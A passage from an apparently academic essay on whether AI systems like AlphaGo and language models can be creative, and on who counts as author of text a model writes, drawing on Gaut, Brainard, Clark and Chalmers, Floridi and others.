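On this account, intentions are evidence of creativity. If someone announces what she is going to make, makes it and can explain how, we can be fairly sure that it wasn't luck. But other things can also be evidence, such as repeated success or a change of approach when something gets in the way. I think this account explains the appeal of Gaut's cases better than the agency requirement does, because it also explains the disagreement about evolution.

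Pearson and colleagues also appeal to the way people talk. They searched Google's collection of digitised books and found that use of the phrase "creative AI" rose steeply from about 2017. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede. Some of those books may deny that AI is creative, and "creative AI" can mean AI for creative work, much as a "creative tool" can be a paintbrush. The counts also stop in 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out.

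### Creating without curiosity

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Lindsay Brainard accepts the agency requirement and adds another condition. She imagines two carpenters who each build a beautiful doll's house. One follows a plan from a library book exactly, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes, trying things and adjusting them to her taste. Only the second carpenter is creative. Gaut explains this with the principle that a creative person can't know precisely in advance both what she is aiming at and how to achieve it.

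Brainard infers that creating always involves finding something out. Creating is also an exercise of agency, and she thinks it would be very surprising if that agency were unrelated to the finding out. So a creative person must be motivated at least partly by curiosity. ChatGPT has no curiosity and pursues nothing until someone tells it to. She concludes that AI "can create, but it cannot be creative."

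People often discover things while pursuing other goals, though. Paul MacCready built his prize-winning human-powered aircraft to pay his debts. According to one historian, Polish codebreakers got further with the German Enigma cipher than the French did because they were more afraid of an invasion. Brainard can answer that MacCready and the codebreakers must have been curious as well, since she requires curiosity only as part of the motive. But if we have to assume curiosity wherever we find creativity, the examples no longer support her condition.

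AlphaGo's search also included a bonus that served part of the purpose of curiosity by directing trials towards moves it had hardly examined. Brainard wouldn't consider this enough, because the carpenter cares what she learns and a model doesn't. That may well be true, but it is the same point Barandiaran and Almendros made in discussing bacteria, that a model has no stake in anything, and the appeal to curiosity adds little to it.

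Some of her evidence is also out of date. She wrote about the models of summer 2023, and cites the finding that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" for working through steps and criticising its own answers. Current models routinely write out long reasoning before they answer. She also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, but developers train models in how to describe themselves, so the statement is poor evidence of whether it has any.

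She is more persuasive about what readers lose. She quotes the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, for whom stories are about one person telling another, "This is the way it feels to me." ChatGPT wrote her a funny sonnet about cheese, but it didn't come from anyone who had tasted cheese. That lack of experience is serious in a love poem but hardly matters in move 37, because nobody studies the game to learn how Go feels to AlphaGo.

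### Doing something creative and being creative

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) try to settle the dispute by separating two senses of "creativity". Functionalist creativity depends on whether the result is observably new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity depends on what produced the result, including the process, the maker's motives and personality, and the maker's exchanges with the surrounding culture.

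They conclude that AI agents built on language models already have functionalist creativity, but only of the combining and exploring kinds. One of their examples is a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. They deny that agents can change the rules of a field. They say an agent may write itself new tools, but it does so with a model of human language, so it remains within what humans have already thought.

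AlphaGo is a good reason to doubt this argument. Its first network modelled human play and gave move 37 odds of one in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move because its search tested it and the results were good. A language model likewise gives some probability to almost any sentence, so the important question is whether anything picks out the unlikely sentences worth keeping. Training that rewards correct answers can do this, and so can a program that checks the model's attempts. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow for the first by making an exception for training that pushes a model away from human patterns. They were writing in April 2026, before that autumn's mathematical proofs, so their verdict on what agents have achieved needs checking against those proofs.

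Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that agents mostly lack ontological creativity. They see agents as an advance over plain language models because an agent can evaluate its own drafts before returning one and can respond to its surroundings, including other agents. But agents still lack motivation of their own, they don't keep learning from experience in a way that changes the underlying model, and they have no intentions or personality. Franceschelli and Musolesi trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness. They say intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but being creative in the strict sense also takes sentience.

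Some conditions on this list aren't necessary even for humans. Someone with severe amnesia could write a good poem without learning anything lasting from it. MacCready was motivated by his debts, which counts against requiring an intrinsic interest in the task. Without these two conditions, only intention remains, which brings us back to the agency requirement.

The functionalist sense, by contrast, is too broad. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that nature is functionally creative, since shells and leaves can strike us as new, surprising and valuable. Showing that a model is functionally creative therefore doesn't show that it did better than a natural process. The claim that matters for co-creation is that the model found something good without relying on luck or copying, which falls between their two senses.

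### An argument or a definition

Two people could agree on every fact about AlphaGo, including how it was built, how its search reached move 37 and what, if anything, it experiences, yet disagree about whether the move was creative. They would make the same predictions about the next game, and no experiment could show that either was wrong. This suggests that the agency requirement is mainly a proposal about what "creative" should mean.

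Paul and Stokes's supporting arguments fit this diagnosis. Their world of instinctive inventors contains nothing creative if creativity requires intention, but someone who doubts that requirement will say it is full of unintended creativity. The sentence about *Guernica* sounds wrong partly because we know that Picasso painted it. "Move 37 was creative, but no one is responsible for it" sounds much less strange. Some people who knew all along that a program was playing called AlphaGo's play creative, so they weren't in the position of the woman on the beach. Lee himself said AlphaGo had shown that much human play was less creative than people had thought.

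Step 4 is the closest to an independent argument, since it gives a reason for using "creative" this way. But "praise" can mean two things. We praise a wine or a view without thinking it deserves credit, but we praise a person for a rescue because she does deserve it. Pearson and colleagues suggest that calling AI creative expresses the first kind of praise. If "creative" can be used that way, step 4 fails. If calling something creative always means giving it credit, step 4 holds, but then "AlphaGo isn't creative" means only that AlphaGo deserves no credit, which few people would dispute.

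Boden didn't think her definition settled whether computers could "really" be creative. In the abstract of *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls this a philosophical question with no clear answer. In *State of the art* (2000), she told readers who thought computers couldn't really be creative that she agreed, though perhaps for different reasons.

Using "creative" only for agents can be useful because it lets us use the word to identify who deserves admiration, and companies can't win that admiration for their products by advertising them as creative. But we then need another word for what distinguished AlphaGo's move 37 from its routine moves.

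### When no agent had the idea

The tool view's claim that the user is the sole maker of the result doesn't follow, even if we accept the agency requirement and agree that no language model is creative. For example, an oyster isn't creative, but the diver who finds its pearl still isn't the pearl's maker.

Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. He put the stone for move 37 on the board, but no one thinks the move was his idea. The engineers who built AlphaGo have a better claim to it, since they wanted AlphaGo to win and designed the search that found the move. They deserve the credit for AlphaGo, but they didn't have the move in mind and couldn't have beaten Lee themselves.

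The poet and programmer Allison Parrish, whom Brainard quotes, takes the tool view of her own work. She says her books are by Allison Parrish, not by "Allison Parrish and a poetry bot". This is reasonable in her case, because she writes the programs that produce her poems, but someone who types one line into ChatGPT has done much less. Brainard, a philosopher who firmly denies that AI is creative, considers everyone who might be responsible for the cheese sonnet, including the engineers, the people who rated the model's replies, the poets in its training text and herself as the user. She concludes that neither these people nor the model seem responsible.

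A defender of the tool view can argue that recognising a good result is itself creative. If the person who knocked over the paints sees that the canvas is good and decides to leave it alone, she has made a creative choice, even though the spill was luck. Marche did something similar when he stopped at the line about fog. But this argument works only when the person does the recognising. The program tested and chose move 37 itself, and the experts in the room needed time to see that it was good.

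## Whether a language model can be part of its user's mind

Defenders of the tool view can also argue that a model is part of its user's mind while she works with it, which would make her the sole maker of the result. This answers the objection that the model supplies things she didn't think of, such as Marche's line about fog, because anything the model thought of would count as her own thought. A poet gets full credit for a simile that surfaces from her memory, and on this argument she should also get full credit for one from ChatGPT.

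The extended-mind thesis is that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking and not merely aids to it. The person and the object then form one system, and according to the philosophers who proposed the thesis, that whole system is the person. If they are right and the thesis covers language models, a novelist who writes with ChatGPT is the only maker of her novel, so the thesis would not support the joint view.

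### Otto and his notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's mind can extend into the tools they use. They start from the video game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Imagining a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning the shape on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then describe a hypothetical player with a brain implant that turns shapes exactly as the button does. We would call that thinking, so they ask why the same operation on a screen shouldn't count.

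According to Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as part of thinking if it were done inside the head.

Their best-known example applies this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

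Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed only that the address was in her memory, because the extra step adds nothing. Clark and Chalmers think it adds nothing in Otto's case either, so they reject the objection that he believed only that the address was in his notebook and learned the address itself by reading it.

They don't think that everything a person consults becomes part of her mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

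1. It is always at hand, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can easily get information from it.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why the entry is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or through tampering with her memory. Clark's later paper *Memento's Revenge* lists only the first three. Otto's notebook meets these and so counts as part of his mind, but a book in Clark's home library doesn't count as part of Clark's. Google on a phone doesn't qualify because people don't automatically believe what they find with it, and another person usually doesn't qualify either.

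We can use the parity principle to identify a process as thinking, but we need the conditions to decide whose thinking it is. On its own, the principle seems to support counting a language model as part of its user's mind. If the comparison with fog had simply occurred to Marche, we would have called it his idea, even though he couldn't have said where it came from. But the same reasoning would make a ghostwriter's drafting part of the client's thinking, because we would count it as such if it took place inside the client's head. Few people would conclude that the client composed the memoir.

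### The mathematician's pencil

The best-known critics of the thesis are the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Clark's answer, they suggest, would be "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that a thing is part of a mind from the fact that it interacts closely with one. Nerve cells, for example, interact closely with the muscles they control but aren't parts of them.

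Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a person's thinking depends on what goes on inside it. They propose two marks of a thinking process. The first is that it involves content whose meaning doesn't depend on people's agreement. A thought about a dog has this kind of content, unlike the word "dog", which means what it does because people agreed on it. The second is that it works by the kinds of mechanism found in brains.

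The first mark doesn't exclude much. Adams and Aizawa admit that they can't say how much of each thinking process must have content of its own. In *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Piredda (2017) points out that defenders of the extended mind never proposed leaving the brain out. Otto has thoughts with content of their own when he reads his notebook, and so does a novelist when she reads a reply from ChatGPT.

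The evidence for the second mark is out of date. Adams and Aizawa argued that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while personal computers, phones and other devices can't, because brains process information differently. Computers now do all three. They may still do them very differently from brains, but pointing to tasks that machines can't do is no longer a good argument for that.

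Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributed much of the dispute to misunderstanding. Aizawa's blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) quotes a reply in which Clark says he can hardly make sense of the question whether a single part of a thinking system, such as a pencil or a neuron, is itself "cognitive". Neither the pencil nor any one of the mathematician's neurons thinks that 2 + 2 = 4. Piredda goes further and denies that there is a fallacy. She thinks close interaction is the right criterion for where a thinking system begins and ends. She grants that nerves aren't parts of muscles, but says both are parts of one neuromuscular system.

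These replies may be enough to defend the thesis, but the argument about authorship still fails. A novelist and a language model could be parts of one thinking system without the model being part of the novelist, just as a nerve and a muscle are parts of one neuromuscular system although the muscle isn't part of the nerve. To show that the novelist is the sole maker, a defender of the tool view has to show that the model is part of her mind in particular.

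The same gap affects *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), which argues that AI systems can go from modelling a user's thinking to being part of it. Its criteria are that the user and system adapt to each other, that the system does the same job as the user's own thinking, and that each causally affects the other. It argues that anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism or name something that such a system still lacks. But a speechwriter who has worked for the same politician for twenty years plausibly meets all three criteria, and the two are still separate people. The criteria give no reason to attribute the speechwriter's ideas to the politician.

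### Three people at a keyboard

Suppose a historian loads fifteen years of her research notes into a program that searches them and passes the relevant ones to a language model, which answers her questions and drafts paragraphs. A chemist uses a model to write a review article. She tells it what to argue, checks every claim against the literature and rewrites what she doesn't like. A student pastes an essay question into a chat window and hands in the reply.

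| Condition | Historian | Chemist | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at hand | Holds while the service works | Holds for her work | Holds only if he always uses it |
| Easily consulted | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds |
| Trusted without checking | Reasonable for finding notes, risky for drafts | Fails | Holds |
| Endorsed earlier | Holds for the notes, fails for new sentences | Fails | Fails |

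**Always at hand.** All three depend on a service that can go down. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services fail. Brief failures don't matter much by his standards, because Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't use her memory while asleep. A more serious difference is that a company can replace the historian's model overnight, while nobody else rewrites Otto's notebook. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when someone thinks with a system, restricting it restricts her thinking and doesn't just change a product. The student meets this condition only if he turns to the model all the time. Clark and Chalmers say that a book someone consults once is much less likely to hold her beliefs.

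**Easily consulted.** A reply takes seconds, but the chemist may need a dozen exchanges to get a usable paragraph. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is unusually poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say that Lucy still believes what she can retrieve slowly, but they become reluctant to say so if she has to struggle and gets mixed results, as the chemist sometimes does.

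**Trusted without checking.** When the historian's program shows her a passage from her notes, she can trust it without checking, much as Otto trusts his notebook. When the model drafts a paragraph from those notes, it may add material from its training, and she may not be able to tell what came from her notes. The chemist doesn't meet this condition and doesn't want to. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that anyone who uses a language model well will not meet it, and that such a model is "consulted, not extended." The student meets the condition completely, and he is the most like Otto of the three.

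Trusting the notebook without checking it is harmless for Otto because he checked the address when he wrote it down. His trust also shows that the entry works as a belief, since he acts on it without further thought, but it doesn't show that the entry is correct. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who wrote "51st Street" by mistake and walks there, and they say the false belief is his own.

An author who trusts a model in this way adopts its mistakes, including those she had no chance to catch. She also gives up much of what would have made the text hers. When the chemist deletes a claim because she knows that the experiment behind it failed to replicate, she contributes her own knowledge to the article. If she stopped checking, the model would come closer to being part of her mind by Clark and Chalmers's test, but she would have contributed less to the article.

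There is some evidence that trusting AI reduces critical thinking. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers, covering 936 real uses of generative AI, in which people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey doesn't show which caused which. They also describe a small and disputed experiment in which 83 percent of the people who wrote an essay with a language model couldn't quote accurately from their essay just afterwards. Poor recall alone doesn't show that the model was outside their minds, since Otto couldn't recite his notebook either.

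The historian meets the condition of earlier endorsement only in part. She accepted her notes when she wrote them, but she has not seen the model's new sentences before. The chemist endorses the text only after the model has produced it, and the student may never have thought about the question at all.

Without the fourth condition, which Clark dropped, a student who relies on a model for everything has a stronger case than the chemist for counting it as part of his mind. If whatever a person's extended mind produces is that person's own work, the student also has a stronger claim to authorship, which is absurd. Restoring the fourth condition would avoid this, but the extended mind would then include only what the user had already thought through, and the argument would no longer make the line about fog Marche's. One could instead say that a thing can be part of someone's mind without making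 that person the author of what it produces, but that would mean abandoning the argument.

A third option is to drop the condition about trust. Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's concept of an "AI extender", which doesn't require the user to accept everything the system produces. The chemist's model could then count as an extension of her mind. But Clark relied on that condition to keep other people's opinions from counting as part of our minds. Without a replacement, a colleague whose advice the chemist weighs and often takes would be part of her mind too.

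### A long history of thinking with tools

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), a short article in Nature Communications. He argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems, which fluidly take in resources from outside the body, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, Clark qualifies this by saying that information outside the head counts as part of the mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the brain knows. He expects more personalised AI to make such integration routine. He seems to have in mind something like the historian's program rather than the student's chat window.

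Research on earlier tools gives Clark some support. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, that linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. A study of experienced doctors who examine the colon for growths points the other way. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

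These findings concern whether a tool harms its user, and a harmful tool could still be part of her mind. But they do bear on authorship in one respect. Margondai and colleagues note that notebooks and calculators took over storage and arithmetic and left the composing to people, whereas a language model composes. Clark is surely right that people have always thought with the help of things around them, but they have also always had help from other people. We can't tell from the history of tools whether a language model is more like a tool or another person.

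### What Otto had already thought through

James O'Sullivan takes up this difference between storing and composing in *Writing is thinking*. He argues that Otto's notebook holds what Otto has already worked through by paying attention and revising, so the thinking remains his, whereas a language model does the thinking itself, or at least performs it. O'Sullivan disputes the common defence that "the idea was mine" and the model only put it into words. In his view, a person about to write a prompt usually has only a hunch, which is compatible with thousands of different texts, many of which contradict one another. Writing would have shown her which of them she could defend. The model gives her one of these texts, and she can't know whether she would have arrived at it herself.

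Clark and Chalmers agree with O'Sullivan that writing is a way of thinking. One of their examples is a philosopher who thinks best by writing, developing her ideas as she goes. They conclude that the page is part of her thinking, while O'Sullivan concludes that whoever produces the sentences does the thinking. Both conclusions can be true when the philosopher writes the sentences herself, but they conflict when something else writes them.

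A defender of the extended mind could reply that some of a writer's sentences also come from brain processes she neither sees nor controls. If we credit her with those sentences, O'Sullivan can't deny her credit for a model's words just because the process that selected them had nothing to do with the writer's judgement. But a writer's brain has been shaped by everything she has read, tried and thrown away, which is a good reason to count even the sentences that surprise her as her own. A general chatbot mostly reflects other people's writing. The historian's program falls somewhere between the writer's brain and the chatbot.

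O'Sullivan also considers dictation, since Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* and nobody doubts he was its author. O'Sullivan replies that an author who dictates still forms, hears and revises the sentences, and he notes that Henry James's prose changed when James began to dictate.

O'Sullivan's argument holds for the student but is weaker for the chemist. She has defended her position for years before she uses the model, and she discovers what she thinks about a new point when she replaces the model's sentence with a better one. Thinking may never be complete before the words are found, as O'Sullivan writes, but much of it can happen beforehand, and more can happen afterwards. Marche, for example, worked out his plot on the ice. O'Sullivan's objection applies most strongly to text that the user neither planned nor revised.

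### Finishing someone else's sentence

The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo think that neither a notebook nor a conversation is the right comparison. Their paper *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with someone at a conference who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but that his writing is too … and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker agrees, repeats it and carries on. The colleague supplied the word, but it expresses an opinion the speaker already held, and she has made it hers.

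In "midtended" cognition, a system's contributions become part of a person's own process of intentionally making something, so the system helps to produce what she then means. She still keeps some sense of being the author. Barandiaran and Almendros coined the word for something between an intention, which comes from inside a person, and an extension, which lies outside her.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind are inadequate for generative AI, because they rest on the assumption that only the person generates anything. The notebook stays as Otto left it, so the more smoothly he uses it, the more clearly the results are his. Smoothness is a poor guide when the object is active. A smart racket that corrected a player's swing might feel like part of her arm, although some of the stroke would come from the racket. They also compare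 writing to pottery. A potter discovers the shape of a pot partly by feeling how the clay responds, but with generative AI the clay has begun to shape itself, guided by the history of pottery and the potter's earlier work.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo measure how closely a person and a system work together by "width" and "depth". Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed, through the whole draft, to everything the writer has ever written and read. Depth is how small the pieces are that the two exchange. At the shallow end, a system delivers a whole text, or a paragraph or sentence at a time. Deeper exchanges involve single words and then letters, and the deepest involve links to the body and the brain. Only exchanges of pieces smaller than a complete unit, such as the word "abstruse", count as midtended. They call it conversation when someone writes a prompt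 and gets back a finished image or email.

By this measure, most co-creation with language models isn't midtended. The chemist and the student are both having conversations, as Marche was when he asked for a simile and refreshed the screen. Programmers who accept suggested code as they type come closer to midtended co-creation. Working with AI agents is further from it, since they return a whole program or chapter.

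Authorship depends largely on why the person accepts the model's suggestion. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that it may be the word she was about to use, or something she could have found with some research, but she may also accept it out of trust, laziness or fear that her own work is worse than the machine's. When a colleague supplies the word "abstruse" for a speaker's opinion of Deleuze, the word belongs to the speaker because she already held the opinion. If she had never read Deleuze and took the opinion along with the word, she would be repeating her colleague.

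A feeling of authorship can't distinguish these cases. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner whose smart glasses whisper the name of a white wine as she is about to order. The wine suits the fish and her tastes, and she may feel that she chose it, but the producer paid for the recommendation. They accept that a user may feel she is the author of a result that isn't entirely an authentic product of her own agency. Midtended cognition explains how a person can come to mean words that she didn't find, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo insist that the process has two sources.

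### A wife's memory and a ship's crew

Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's mind might extend into another's. Their example is the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife, Nell, who rarely forgot them, recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a person's beliefs can be partly in a spouse, a secretary or a collaborator if there is enough trust and reliance.

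This reading doesn't support the tool view. If some of John Wooden's memory was in his wife Nell's head, she was still remembering along with him. Likewise, a novelist whose mind extends into her editor's doesn't become the source of the editor's ideas. So if a language model has anything like a mind of its own, a user whose mind extends into it has a partner and can't claim to have done everything herself. If it doesn't, the comparison with Nell fails, and whether the model is part of the user's mind depends again on the conditions for Otto's notebook.

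The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed another approach, called distributed cognition, in the 1990s. He studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and another drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. No single person worked out the position, and the instruments and chart did part of the job, so Hutchins studied the people and equipment together as one system.

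*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended-mind thesis, which concerns when an object becomes part of one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, which concerns how a group of people and objects shares a task. Several writers have applied distributed cognition to AI. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) argues that a language model can be a partner in such a system without having intentions, because it only needs to affect the reasoning. In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) treats the interaction as the unit of study in co-creation and argues that a finished picture or text can't show how the participants adapted to each other.

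The joint view fits most naturally here, and it is a good way to study how people work with AI. We see the student's essay quite differently when we know that he sent one prompt and changed nothing. But choosing a unit to study doesn't settle who made the result. Hutchins's unit includes the chart, and nobody gives the chart part of the credit for finding the ship's position.

Studying the group as a whole also doesn't show that the contributions have merged, as the joint view requires. The crew's work depends on keeping each sailor's contribution separate. Each bearing comes from a particular sailor sighting a particular landmark, and the log records it. If the lines on the chart don't meet, the navigator can search the log for the wrong bearing.

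## What makes someone the author of a text a model wrote

A log like the navigator's can show who supplied each part of a story, but not which contributions make someone its author. Recent work offers four main answers: the author is the person whose reasons shape the work, the person who chooses skilfully, the person who designs the work, or a network of people and texts. A single case in which the model produces every sentence makes these answers easier to compare.

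Suppose a retired nurse asks a language model for a 2,000-word story about a night porter and a patient who writes letters to his dead brother. The first draft ends with the patient at peace. She rejects it, telling the model that in thirty years she never saw anyone make peace at three in the morning. In the fourth draft the porter secretly posts one of the letters, an idea she hadn't thought of. She decides the story is really about the porter's loneliness, so she has the model cut the patient's daughter and move the scene where he posts the letter to the first page. She stops after nine drafts. Her nephew types the same opening request, reads the reply once and sends it to a magazine.

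### What Barthes and Foucault were arguing about

In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes attacked the habit of explaining a text by its writer's life and intentions. He called a text "a tissue of quotations drawn from the innumerable centres of culture" and replaced the author with a "scriptor", who only mixes existing writing. He argued that a text's meaning comes together in the reader, and that giving a text an author limits what it can mean.

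In "What Is an Author?" (1969), Michel Foucault asked what an author's name does. It groups some texts together, sets them apart from others and affects how they circulate. Many texts have no author in his sense, including private letters, which have a signer, and contracts, which have a guarantor. He thought texts began to have authors when the authorities wanted someone to punish for them.

*The question of AI authorship* applies both theories to language models. It suggests that "the AI author is already dead" because no consciousness lies behind the text, and that readers and critics supply the meaning. Matějková and Ircing, in *The Author was Killed by an AI*, find that a model closely fits Barthes's description of the scriptor. But they think any scriptor, human or artificial, needs an author with a reason for producing the text.

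The resemblance is real, but Barthes was writing about interpretation, and his thesis applied to Balzac as much as to anyone. Balzac, not his printer, wrote his stories, even if readers may ignore what he meant. Readers can interpret the nurse's story and her nephew's with equal freedom, so Barthes doesn't help us tell the two apart. Foucault is more useful because he separates the function of a name on a cover from the work of making the book.

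### Reasons that change the work

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, starts from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the relevant human reasons. In creative work those reasons are rarely settled in advance, so Cao looks at how they develop. There are four conditions:

- The person's reasons can form and change while the work is under way.
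- She considers the changes and accepts or rejects them, even if all she can say is that something is wrong.
- The changes make a difference to the course of the work.
- She can refuse what the system offers and set off in a direction it didn't suggest.

Cao also requires an identifiable human who understands the system's part in the work and can answer for the main choices.

The nurse meets all of these. The model suggested the posted letter, but she saw what it meant for the story and changed the rest to fit. Her nephew fails to meet them. Cao gives the example of a request for "a cat in boots", which a system can satisfy perfectly while its default style determines how the picture looks. Pressing the button another forty times wouldn't make the user the author if they only reacted to what appeared.

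The nephew might still write the magazine an eloquent letter about his themes, but he wouldn't meet Cao's third condition, which requires that his reasons made a difference at the time. He would have sent the same text even if he had cared about something else entirely.

Cao concedes that these conditions don't fully account for authorship. A book editor whose advice redirects a novel can meet them all without becoming its author. The nurse did much of what such an editor does, but no person filled the novelist's role. Cao allows several people to share authorship and asks only for anyone credited to show how her judgement shaped the relevant decisions. That is a sensible rule for credit, but it doesn't settle how large a share makes someone an author.

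### Curators and archers

In *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing*, Rodrigues (2025) calls the person who works with a model a curator, rather than an editor or a supervisor. A curator selects and arranges material to make a new whole with its own meaning, whereas an editor refines a work that an author has already conceived, and a supervisor guides another agent.

Rodrigues, writing about philosophy and academic work, thinks the curator needs three kinds of knowledge. She must know how to ask, since a prompt like "talk about free will" will produce a useless summary. She must be able to judge the reply, for instance by noticing that a fluent paragraph on Kant's ethics subtly misstates it. And she must know the subject well enough to check the claims and inferences herself.

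Rodrigues's later "Apt Curation Model", published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, builds on the philosopher Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge. In Sosa's standard example, an archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of her skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Rodrigues, the author is the person whose skill in planning, questioning, checking and combining makes the text succeed, whether or not that person wrote the sentences. He denies that a model's opacity turns this success into luck. The archer example supports this, since her shot can be apt even if she doesn't know why the wood of her bow bends.

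By this test, the nurse is the author to the extent that what she did made the story good. Her nephew's story succeeds by luck, even if the magazine accepts it. But what counts as success is less clear in fiction than in philosophy, where a curator can ask whether the claims are true and the argument holds.

The museum comparison is also a problem for Rodrigues, because the curator of a Vermeer exhibition is the author of the exhibition and not of the Vermeers. Rodrigues could answer that nobody else has a claim to the model's sentences, but that doesn't make the curator their author. Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, argues that Rodrigues first needs to give reasons for using the word "author" in this way, and to weigh them against the other purposes the word serves. The curator is a good candidate for author if we want to know who vouches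 for an argument, but a poor one if we want to know who came up with the words.

### Bernini's columns

Rodrigues borrowed the term "distant writing" from Luciano Floridi, who compares the user to an architect. Floridi's *Distant Writing* describes a "meta-author" who designs a text and leaves the writing to a model. She conceives the idea, sets requirements for style, characters and plot, and turns them into prompts. She then refines the model's output over several rounds, checks it for coherence, perhaps with a different model, and assembles the final version. She decides when to stop, and by approving the text she takes responsibility for it.

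Floridi tried distant writing in *Encounters*, which brings together minor characters from different English-language novels and links their meetings in a chain. He thinks the method is most worthwhile for work that would be very hard to do by hand. A writer could use it to test how much of *Pride and Prejudice* would stay the same if Elizabeth Bennet accepted Mr Collins. The writer would still choose which of many such questions are interesting.

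The nurse is clearly a meta-author, but her nephew may be one too. He had an idea, stated a requirement and approved the result. He did no refining, but Floridi sets no minimum for it.

Floridi points out that Bernini neither made nor put in place the 284 columns in St Peter's Square, but the colonnade is still his. The comparison gives the user too much credit, because Bernini decided the form and position of the columns, which are what visitors admire, whereas the nurse decided the plot and left nearly every sentence to the model. Floridi also observes that each model has habits of rhythm, structure and word choice that persist whatever style the user asks for. He calls these its "dataprint" and distinguishes them from a writer's voice, which involves deliberate choices. So no one chose part of the story's style, and the nurse has reason to doubt how much of the story is her own work.

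Floridi also mentions Popes Julius II and Alexander VII, without whose commissions Raphael and Bernini might never have produced some of their masterpieces. He contrasts these artists with people who use language models, who can commission themselves. But the nephew has more in common with the popes than with Bernini, because he said what he wanted and the model worked out what it would be like.

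### Sharing authorship with everyone

A relational account traces a text to several sources rather than one originator. *The question of AI authorship* cites the legal scholars Carys Craig and Ian Kerr, who want the law to abandon the Romantic idea of the author as a lone creator and treat authorship as a matter of relations. The paper adds that AI can be part of such relations too. On this account, the nurse's story comes from the nurse, the model, the many people whose writing the model was trained on, and the readers who make sense of the story.

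All these people played a part, but the same list also fits the nephew's story and, if we take the model off it, *Middlemarch*. An account that gives every text much the same authors can't explain why the nurse has a better claim to authorship than her nephew.

Relational theorists also disagree about whether a model can be an author. Uebel and Hamamra, whose paper Foucault News (2026) summarises, draw on Barthes and Foucault and call authorship relational, yet they consider "AI authorship" a category mistake. They argue that a statistical system can't be accountable, be vulnerable or justify itself to others. They want identifiable people to act as stewards of what such systems produce and to remain answerable for it. They exclude the model because it can't answer for a text, a requirement that someone who believes in lone genius could also hold.

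### From dictation to a commission

People directed other people's writing, painting and building long before they directed models, and these older cases differ in how much the director decides. Someone who dictates a text decides every word. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that writing a text down is neither necessary nor sufficient for being its author, since nobody becomes the author of the Bible by copying it. So the nurse doesn't need to have typed the story to be its author, but she didn't dictate it either. She is closer to a manager who tells an assistant to write a polite rejection letter. We call it the manager's letter largely because nobody cares about the wording.

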